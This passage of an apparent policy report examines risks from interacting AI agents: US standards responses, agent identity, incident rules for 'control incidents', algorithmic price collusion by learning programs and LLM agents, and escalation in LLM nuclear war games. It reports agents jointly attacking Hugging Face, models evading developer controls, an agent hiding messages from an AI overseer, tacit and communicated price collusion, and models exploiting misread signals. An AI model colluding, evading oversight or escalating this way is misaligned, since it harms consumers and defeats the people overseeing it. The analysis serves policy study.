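CNAS wanted CAISI to do most of the research itself. CAISI would run realistic simulations quickly and at large scale to look for conflict, miscoordination and collusion, and would test how networks of agents handle sudden changes. For example, a tester could cut off a data feed that many agents share and watch whether one agent's bad guess spreads to the rest. CNAS also proposed monitoring partnerships with platforms such as OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents that keep acting on their behalf. This may be its most useful suggestion, since researchers know much less about how agents interact in real use than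 in simulations.

Other respondents gave the subject less space. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit supported by leading AI developers. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) lists four main security concerns, none of which is interaction between agents, and recommends research on multi-agent interaction in a single sentence. The response from CCC and CRA (2026), which represent computing researchers, includes cascading failures among the main challenges it lists.

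CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that agents may misinterpret one another's outputs. But it defined a multi-agent system as one whose agents coordinate towards a collective goal. This definition excludes competitors' agents, and therefore most conflict and price collusion.

### Agent identities and the case against new rules

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, argued that NIST could not answer its questions about security without considering how agents prove who they are and who is responsible for them. It attributed many of the risks to weak governance rather than weak encryption. For instance, companies keep improvised lists of trusted agents and have poor ways of withdrawing that trust.

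Hayum and colleagues illustrate what is missing with Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which protects the messages that agents exchange but doesn't show an agent who built the other one or which model it runs. They accept that knowing the developer would not prove an agent safe, but it would at least let others judge the agent by the developer's reputation.

By contrast, CCIA urged the government to define the safety outcomes it wants and let companies decide how to build agents. It also wanted officials to check whether existing laws were enough before adding new ones. CEI (2026), a free-market research organisation, quoted a warning against forcing new products into "a rigid framework" but did not discuss interacting agents.

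The two camps disagree less than they seem to. CCIA objects to prescriptive rules but not to IDs, and it describes an agent that books an appointment with a travel agency and presents a token to prove its identity and its permission to book.

Two of CEI's proposals could make it easier to test competitors' agents together. It asked for regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under official supervision, and for an antitrust safe harbour for companies that collaborate on AI safety. Federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so a company planning a joint test has less guidance on what it may share.

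CCIA's case for leaving methods to industry is much stronger for identity than for collusion. A business benefits from knowing whose agent it is dealing with, so agent IDs could spread without a law once a good standard exists. But it gains nothing from discovering that its own pricing agent colludes with a competitor's, so voluntary standards are less likely to be enough for collusion.

Voluntary standards can also become hard to refuse, which could make them more effective than their legal status suggests. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use NIST's standards as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to include them in their terms. NIST's choice of design would then matter more, because every other company would have to build on the one it picked. Several supporters of agent identity were promoting their own approaches. For example, GoDaddy, which sells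 domain names, proposed a naming system for agents that relies on domains.

### What NIST has published since

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February, while the request was still open. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research, including work on identity to enable "secure human-agent and multi-agent interactions". Its stated aims are confident adoption of agents and American dominance of the technology. The initiative focuses more on enabling agents to interact than on investigating the harm their interactions could cause.

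In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to its abstract, respondents widely agreed that agents create new security threats and that worries about security hold back adoption. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The abstract does not single out interaction between agents.

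NIST has made more progress on identity. In February it published a concept paper that drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October its staff and a co-author from MITRE, a research organisation, set out ten principles for agent identity systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the main ideas are that each agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it, and that its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. It should also leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter.

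These principles help with confused deputy attacks, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its authority. Suppose a visitor's agent asks a company's payroll agent to open a salary file. The payroll agent has permission to open the file, but the visitor does not. A system that followed the principles would check whom the payroll agent was acting for and refuse the request.

Such checks would not stop harm from agents that stay within their permissions. In the fly-book episode, Amazon knew who the sellers were, and each was entitled to set its own price, yet the book's price passed $23 million. The work on identity is also unfinished. Biometric Update reports that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

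The principles are guidance on the four-step scale, as is the Five Eyes advice on agentic AI, to which American cybersecurity agencies contributed.

### What California requires

California went further in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and requires the large developers among them to also publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

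A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

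The wording "materially contribute" helps cover harm from several agents, because a model doesn't have to be the only cause. If agents from two companies together shut down a hospital network and more than 50 patients died, neither developer could claim that the definition doesn't apply just because the other's agent was also involved.

The rest of the definition fits harms from interacting agents much less well. In the hypothetical antibiotic shortage, many patients could die, but ordering too much medicine is not a listed act. The harm from hiring agents that gradually learn to reject people with career breaks would come from neither a listed act nor a single incident.

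The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but nothing suggests that it caused harm on the required scale. It might still be reportable under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. These criteria would apply in the same way whether one agent or 700 took part.

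### After the attack on Hugging Face

The United States has a voluntary White House accord of 29 September, and the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission have opened inquiries into AI companies. None of these counts as a duty or enforcement on the four-step scale.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" here just means AI, because a recent executive order directed federal agencies to change the term. CAISI's name also changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

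The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the work to a White House plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026, so it was not simply a reaction to the attack.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which "one or more" agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's rules or safeguards. The definition covers groups of agents as well as single agents. It also addresses a complaint from Anthropic and Microsoft, in their responses to CAISI, that existing federal guidance on incidents did not fit an agent that has legitimate access and then causes harm.

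An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it. The term is harder to apply when agents instruct one another. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent assigned tasks to others, but no operator or outside attacker had told it to, so the group's conduct fits the definition.

Whether an event is a control incident is less clear when the agents belong to different companies. If a supplier's agent persuades a buyer's agent to exceed its spending limit, the buyer has had a control incident only when the supplier's agent does not count as an adversarial source. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed. A malicious message that spread from agent to agent would therefore probably be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, not a control incident.

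The recommended safeguards mainly aim to contain agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should define each agent's intended limits, restrict its network access to an approved list, and plant hidden markers that reveal when it has gone where it should not. Like other forms of isolation, these measures suit a test better than a business whose agent has to deal with other companies' agents.

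The agencies also ask companies to share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's centre and the NSA. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had proposed a standard format for recording both blocked and successful attempts in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. If that format also listed the other agents involved, the centre could start to count how often agents cause incidents together.

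Outsiders probably would not see the results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

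## Is algorithmic price collusion a usable precedent?

Algorithmic price collusion is good evidence that separately run programs can harm people without anyone intending it, but it is a weaker precedent for what governments can do about interacting AI agents. Authorities have punished companies that used software to carry out a price-fixing scheme, but there appears to be no successful case against companies whose programs independently learnt to keep prices high. Competition law also has little bearing on many other kinds of collusion, such as one agent helping another to evade its overseer.

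### How programs can learn to keep prices high

Two sellers of similar products both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can earn still more for a while by undercutting the other. High prices therefore last only if a seller that cuts its price soon ends up worse off. Cartel members arrange this by agreement. In tacit collusion, there is no agreement or communication, and each seller keeps its price high because it expects its rival to respond to a price cut with one of its own.

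Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple pricing programs could reach this result by themselves. The programs learnt by trial and error, using Q-learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge next, given the two prices that the sellers charged in the last round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 pairs of past prices, and so 3,375 estimates. At first the program picks prices at random, and over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. After each round it updates one estimate:

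new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is $600, the program earns $32 this round, and its highest estimate for any price in the next round is $620. The new estimate is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32 + 0.95 × 620), or about $603. A price that earns well now but leads to low profits later will gradually get a low estimate.

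To measure how far the programs got, Calvano and colleagues compared their profits with two benchmarks, the profit from ordinary competition and the profit if a monopolist controlled both sellers:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion. For a market of 100 potential customers and a product that costs $1 to supply, the formulas from the main experiment give these figures:

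| Price at both sellers | Customers per seller | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | 47 | $22.29 | 0% |
| $1.77 | 42 | $32.10 | 86% |
| $1.92 (monopoly) | 36 | $33.75 | 100% |

The middle row is (32.10 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29), or about 86%. The programs averaged 85% in the main experiment, 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Early experiments with people found that tacit collusion was common between two sellers and almost never happened among four or more, though some later experiments found more of it.

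A high profit gain does not prove collusion, because badly trained programs might have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In a typical case, both sellers start at $1.78 and one drops to $1.58. By the same formulas, its profit rises from about $32.30 to $35.50. In the next round, both programs charge about $1.55 and earn about $25.40 each, so the program that cut its price gains about $3 in the first round and loses about $7 in the second, compared with its starting profit. Prices usually take five to seven rounds to recover. Cutting the price was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, which made it impossible to punish a price cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

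The main practical obstacle was time. With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or roughly eight years at five minutes per round. Prices began to rise well before that, but few businesses would accept years of random pricing. Training a program in advance helped only partly. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain dropped to about 20%, but recovered in less than a tenth of the original time.

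### Language models don't need the training

Language models remove this obstacle because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents built on GPT-4 into nearly the same market for just 300 rounds. Each agent knew its product's cost, its own recent sales and profits, and both sellers' recent prices. It could also leave notes for itself. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or tell it that its rival was a computer. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

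The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the second, they noted that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first, and profits were close to those of a monopoly. A shop owner could easily have written either version, and a regulator who read them would have had little reason to object to one and not the other.

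Agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. A model's written reasoning may not be what causes its behavior, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans affected prices. They returned to early rounds, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the round again. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Using a sentence about undercutting instead lowered them by a similar amount. The written plans therefore influence prices, but the effect is small compared with the overall rise. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes when they replaced the plan, so the plan was not the only thing that changed.

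Fish and colleagues use "collusion" broadly, for any case in which learning programs produce prices above the competitive level without a person designing that outcome. Calvano and colleagues also require a pattern of rewards and punishments. By that stricter standard, the evidence on language models is uneven. With the first version of the instructions, an agent raised its price by about 10 cents for each extra dollar its rival had charged in the previous round. With the second, it raised its price by only about 2 cents, too small a response to be much of a threat to a rival that cuts its price.

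GPT-4 is an old model, but the August 2026 revision of the study reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 and when the two sellers use different kinds of pricing agents. Other recent experiments have studied more than price matching between two sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes one in which language-model firms with a memory divided up markets without exchanging messages. It also cites work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and their sellers, rather than rivals, separately learn to exploit the biases of shoppers' AI agents. Fish and colleagues report that when Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave agents ways to communicate in 2026, the agents used them to collude.

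### Do programs collude in real markets?

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Hammond and colleagues used as a case study in their 2025 report. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied prices at every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. The researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station adjusted its prices, how large the adjustments were, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within about four weeks. About 30% of stations met the test, most of them in mid-2017.

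They then compared margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, in different local markets:

| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts the software | No significant change |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

Margins rose only where both rivals had adopted the software, and only about a year after they had done so, which could be the time the programs needed to learn. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station without competitors should have benefited too. Where both rivals had adopted, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once. Prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or about €2 for a 50-litre tank.

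The study's researchers had to guess who used the software, and their estimate of the effect changed between drafts, with another version giving 28%. The finding that margins rise has been more consistent. Harrington (2024) quotes a later version in which margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if all of them adopt the software. He also notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If rival stations bought the same product, its design may explain some of the rise, and the programs would have been less independent than those in the simulations. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company they mention.

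Critics can reasonably object that the simulated markets are too simple, with a handful of sellers, steady costs and, usually, no newcomers. When Calvano and colleagues let an extra seller enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and price cuts were often profitable. Software that predicts demand better could even make collusion harder in some markets, because a seller that expects a surge has more to gain by undercutting its rivals during the surge. Fish and colleagues accept that their market omits many complexities of real ones.

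They also cite research by Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. That is consistent with collusion, but a company could also raise its markup by learning what its own customers will pay. The simulations show that programs can sustain high prices without an agreement, and the fuel study makes it likely that something similar has happened in at least one real market, but neither shows how common such pricing is.

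### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. British law uses similar terms. A company that watches its rival's prices and independently decides to match them does not breach these rules, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

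A ban on tacit collusion would be hard to obey, since a petrol station can hardly set a sensible price while ignoring the station across the road. Calvano and colleagues note that authorities have also been lenient because they regard tacit collusion between people as extremely difficult. That reason is much weaker if four programs can collude tacitly.

The easiest cases involve people who agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. David Topkins, a former executive at an online poster seller, agreed with competitors to coordinate prices on Amazon's marketplace and wrote code to do it. In April 2015 he agreed to plead guilty in the United States to price fixing and to pay a $20,000 fine. In 2016 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined another poster seller, Trod, £163,371 for a similar arrangement on Amazon's UK site. Both cases count as enforcement on the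 four-step scale, but the software only carried out what people had already agreed.

Cases about a shared platform are harder because the companies may never have spoken to one another. Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In 2009 its administrator sent the agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts, then built the cap into the system. In January 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if an agency knew of the message and did nothing, a court could presume it had joined a concerted practice. The agency could rebut the presumption, for example by publicly objecting or reporting the cap to the authorities. But sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

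RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software based each landlord's recommendations on competitors' confidential data. *Looking Ahead on US Antitrust Enforcement and Tech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that RealPage agreed in November 2025 to stop sharing such data among landlords. The department has since proposed a judgment against Willow Bridge, a large apartment manager. It would bar Willow Bridge's pricing software from using confidential data from other companies or even from other Willow Bridge properties, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. These settlements change what the companies may do, but they are not rulings that the companies broke the law.

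### One hotel program, two court decisions

Two American appeals courts have ruled in lawsuits against hotels that used pricing software from the same supplier, Cendyn. On 15 August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City.

Both sets of customers originally alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a central company (the hub). They had to show that the hotels had agreed among themselves, not just that each had a contract with Cendyn. The Las Vegas customers dropped this claim on appeal, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2*. They argued instead that the separate contracts together raised room prices. The Ninth Circuit held in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group,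 LLC* (2025) that this was not enough to state a claim. In its opinion, published by FindLaw, the court accepted that hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed with one another to follow the software's prices.

The Atlantic City customers alleged more. They said that each hotel gave Cendyn current, confidential data on prices and occupancy, that the software used competitors' data in its recommendations, and that hotels accepted about 90% of those recommendations. Room rates rose even as occupancy fell, though hotels competing to fill empty rooms would be expected to lower them. The hotels replied that they could override any recommendation. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* explains that the customers also alleged that hotels faced practical obstacles to overriding recommendations and received a score for how often they did so. The Third Circuit found that all this could support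 an inference of agreement.

Lawyers differ over whether the two courts disagree about the law. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes an arguable split, whereas *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different results to the facts that the customers alleged. The second explanation seems better, because the Ninth Circuit did not have to rule on a hub-and-spoke claim or on pooled confidential data. However, the Third Circuit was less demanding in one respect, because it did not require customers to explain how the software worked before they had access to internal evidence, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos* (2026).

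Neither decision settles whether the hotels fixed prices. Martino, Weiss and colleagues, in *United States*, stress that the Third Circuit allowed the lawsuit to proceed but did not find that anyone had broken the law. The ruling is therefore not yet an example of enforcement. Most American courts seem to look for an allegation that competitors supplied confidential data which the software pooled to recommend prices, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*. Without that allegation, courts have generally dismissed claims of an agreement between the users.

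Pricing programs that learn separately from public prices share no confidential data and have no central party coordinating them. No court or authority appears to have found a company liable for collusion on those facts alone.

### New laws, and the view in Europe

California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. Both laws count as duties on the four-step scale, but they focus on software that several businesses share.

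California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The definition covers any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. If two shops gave the same language model each other's public prices, their method might meet that definition, but they would break the law only if there were also a conspiracy or coercion. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because customers no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

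New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies only to residential rents. It treats a landlord as party to an unlawful agreement if the landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords. This avoids much of the argument about whether the landlords agreed, but the law would not cover two landlords whose separate agents only watched each other's advertisements. New Jersey followed in 2026 with a law on algorithmic rent-setting.

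The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors state that a company cannot escape liability because an algorithm set its prices. The Commission compares the algorithm to an employee or consultant under the company's control. This settles who is responsible for an infringement, but an infringement still requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has studied algorithmic price collusion since at least 2018, when it considered shared software a more immediate risk than programs that learn to collude by themselves. In 2021 it accepted that simulations gave reason to worry about such learned collusion, but noted that there was little real-world evidence of it.

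The CMA does have one power it could use against tacit collusion. After a market investigation, it can order changes in a market where competition works badly, even if no company has broken the law. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. For instance, an authority could use such a power to limit how often petrol stations change their prices, without proving an agreement between them. It would still need good evidence that the limit would help, since it could also delay price cuts.

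### How well does the comparison fit AI agents?

Proving an agreement might sometimes be easier with AI agents than with older pricing programs. Q-learning programs leave only tables of numbers, whereas agents built on language models may exchange messages and write down their plans. If one agent wrote "I'll stay at $1.90 if you do" and the other accepted, an investigator would have something close to a written agreement.

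It would be less clear whether the companies had agreed. The Eturas judgment depended on whether a travel agency knew about the message, and a company could argue that no employee ever saw what its agent received. The Commission's comparison with an employee suggests that this defence should fail, but its guidelines do not bind the courts. The old problem remains when agents never exchange messages. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered that it would not. A careful seller could get the same assurance and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

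Detection from market data worked in Germany because fuel stations must report every price change to a public authority, so researchers could compare thousands of local markets. Many agents will negotiate in private, where no such record exists. Even complete price data would show that prices were high but not why. To calculate the profit gain, an authority would also need to know the sellers' costs and estimate what customers would do at other prices.

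On the other hand, an authority can run tests on a program that it cannot run on a sales manager. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand access to suspect programs and run them in a simulated market. An investigator could then force one program to cut its price and check whether the others punish it by lowering theirs. With language models, the investigator would also need the exact version of the model, the instructions and the agent's notes, because small differences in wording can change the result. Such tests would be much more useful if companies were required to keep these records.

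American officials share the Commission's impatience with companies that blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Attribution is fairly simple when a known shop sets its own prices. With AI agents, however, one company may sell the product, another may have built the agent and a third may have trained the model. On the open web, it may also be unclear who owns the agent.

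Suppose two shops use agents built on the same language model, and the model tends to avoid price wars. The model's developer influences both shops' prices, as a hub would, but it does not use one shop's confidential data to advise the other, so the arrangement would probably not meet the test that American courts have applied to shared software. The shops also have no agreement with each other, and could reasonably argue in their defence that each merely bought a popular product. The law could hold each shop responsible for its own agent and still find that no one had broken the law.

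Remedies are the weakest part of the comparison. A fine can deter people from making an agreement, and a judgment can stop a supplier from pooling data, but when programs learn independently there is no agreement to end and no shared data to remove. An authority could try to regulate the instructions that companies give their agents, but in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, even instructions that mentioned undercutting led to prices above the competitive level. Changing the market seems more promising. For example, an online marketplace could give more prominence to the seller that has recently cut its price, which would make undercutting more profitable. The marketplace would need a reason to do so, particularly if it takes a share of each sale.

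### What competition law does not cover

Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" for much more than price-fixing, and competition law would reach only some of it.

| What the agents do | Would competition law apply? |
|---|---|
| Carry out a price agreement between their companies | Yes |
| Agree on prices in messages that no employee sees | Probably, but this is largely untested |
| Follow shared software that pools rivals' confidential data | Often, if the evidence supports an agreement |
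| Learn separately to keep prices high | Usually not, without an agreement |
| Cooperate within one company to harm an outsider | No, because there is only one company |
| Help one another to evade an overseer | No, unless this also restricts competition |

The last two rows contain some of the most serious examples. All the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, so they could not have formed a cartel however closely they worked together. An agent that hides a message from an AI overseer may defeat an important safety check without affecting any price. Laws on computer crime, fraud or product safety may apply to these harms, but experience with cartels helps little in detecting or preventing them.

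Miscoordination and conflict are even further from the usual concern of competition law, which is too little competition. If two companies' purchasing agents compete for scarce medicine until patients go without, the companies have competed too hard. A rule that made them share the stock fairly might require the kind of cooperation that competition authorities normally distrust.

Companies that want to cooperate on making their agents safer already have to consider antitrust risk. A lawsuit filed in the third quarter of 2026 accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Developers who test their agents together would therefore be wise not to discuss prices or release dates.

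## Have arms-control forums dealt with escalation at machine speed?

Arms-control forums have named escalation as a danger of military AI, but none has adopted a binding rule on how opposing automated systems react to each other. The main talks, on autonomous weapons, deal with how one side's weapons treat their targets. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an alert channel, which is the most relevant step so far, but they were still developing it in November. Almost all the evidence for the danger comes from simulations.

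### How two automated systems could escalate a crisis

Suppose countries A and B both patrol a disputed strait with ships and drones, and each uses software for much of the work.

1. A sends drones closer to watch B's ships. B's software combines radar and camera data and classifies the drones as the start of an attack.
2. The software recommends jamming the drones and launching some of B's own. An officer has seconds to approve this, or commanders approved such responses before the patrol began.
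3. A's software detects the jamming and the launch. It cannot tell that B meant them defensively, so it recommends a response too.
4. Each side sees the other reacting faster and shortens its own checks, because the slower side could lose its ships.
5. By the time senior officials understand what happened, both sides have real attacks to answer.

Neither country needs an aggressive policy for this to happen. Suppose both order a strictly proportionate response, so that each system launches as many drones as it believes it faces. A starts with 10 drones, and each system overestimates the other's force by 20%. After *n* replies, the latest launch is 10 × 1.2ⁿ drones. Five minutes into the incident, the outcome depends on how long each reply takes:

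| Time per reply | Replies in five minutes | Drones in the latest launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 5 | 25 |
| 10 seconds | 30 | 2,374 |

The orders and the errors are the same in every row. In the first row, officials have time to phone the other side after a single exchange. In the last row, both sides would run out of drones and might turn to missiles before anyone had finished a phone call.

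If B's system instead underestimated A's force by 20%, each pair of replies would multiply the force by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the incident would fade. A tester who examined only A's system could not tell whether the incident would escalate or fade, just as nobody could judge one bookseller's pricing rule without knowing the other's.

Automation can also calm a crisis. Accurate software might recognise a false alarm that would have panicked a tired officer, and quicker analysis could give leaders more time to think. The danger arises when a military uses that time to act sooner instead.

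### Weapons, advice and nuclear command

Governments discuss different military uses of AI in different forums. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. According to A News, not all military drones are autonomous, and not all autonomous weapons use AI. A decision-support system analyses information and recommends actions, but a person decides. Nuclear command covers the systems that warn of an attack, advise leaders and transmit their orders.

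| Use of AI | Who acts | Where governments mainly discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The weapon, once someone activates it | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons |
| Decision support | A person, on the software's advice | REAIM summits, the US-led political declaration, the UN General Assembly |
| Nuclear command | National leaders, possibly with AI advice | Statements by nuclear-armed states, the General Assembly |
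| Agents that escape control or attack computer networks | The agent | The US–China channel |

A crisis could involve all four, and no single forum would cover the whole of it. For example, an autonomous drone might sink a boat, a decision-support system might recommend striking the drone's base, and leaders might then receive a warning about nuclear forces.

### What war games with language models found

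In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an influential early experiment in which copies of one language model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. They repeated this with five models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: most models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Developers have long since replaced the models used in the experiment. Chandler Smith, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also co-wrote the 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

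Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could respond more aggressively than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of an invented nuclear power. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

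In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Some models then chose to exploit the mistake, reasoning that their opponent would now think them more reckless than they were. This is an example of a misread signal, and it suggests that a country may not always want to explain its accidents.

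The most useful result for the debate about interacting agents comes from games with the same alliance scenario and different players:

| Players | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | Nuclear alerts and posturing | 40 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 19 turns |
| Claude and Gemini | Threat of an all-out nuclear strike | 16 turns |

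A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have seen a long, tense stand-off and could have wrongly concluded that the scenario was fairly safe. This example illustrates the problem, but one or two games per pairing are too few to measure it.

Time limits also changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concludes that testers should vary the time frame as well as the scenario. He acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

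### How much do the games prove?

The scoring offers a simpler explanation for the lack of concessions than the models' character does. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, so a player that conceded would normally have lost ground. A lead of five points won the game. The instructions also encouraged risk-taking. In some scenarios, the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again, and one leader's profile described him as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. But the scoring cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games under the same rules and lost.

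The stakes were also fictional, so a model faced no real consequences for destroying a country. No cabinet, ally or general could object to its decisions. Payne himself notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The games are more relevant to models that advise leaders, because a leader under pressure might accept a recommendation without much scrutiny.

Jensen and colleagues directly studied the advice models give on nuclear policy. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country was deciding and how the text framed the danger. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats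 rather than use. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

These figures look far lower than Payne's, but they count single answers, and his count whole games. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so two players made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45

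or 45%. Repetition alone can therefore turn a rare recommendation into a common outcome. The rest of the gap probably reflects the scoring, the instructions and the way the players provoked each other.

Jensen and colleagues also found that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. This matters more than their first finding for governments that want to use such systems, because an official who asked twice could get different advice and an opponent would have little basis for predicting it. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers do not judge whether this reflects bias or a sensible reading of North Korea's position.

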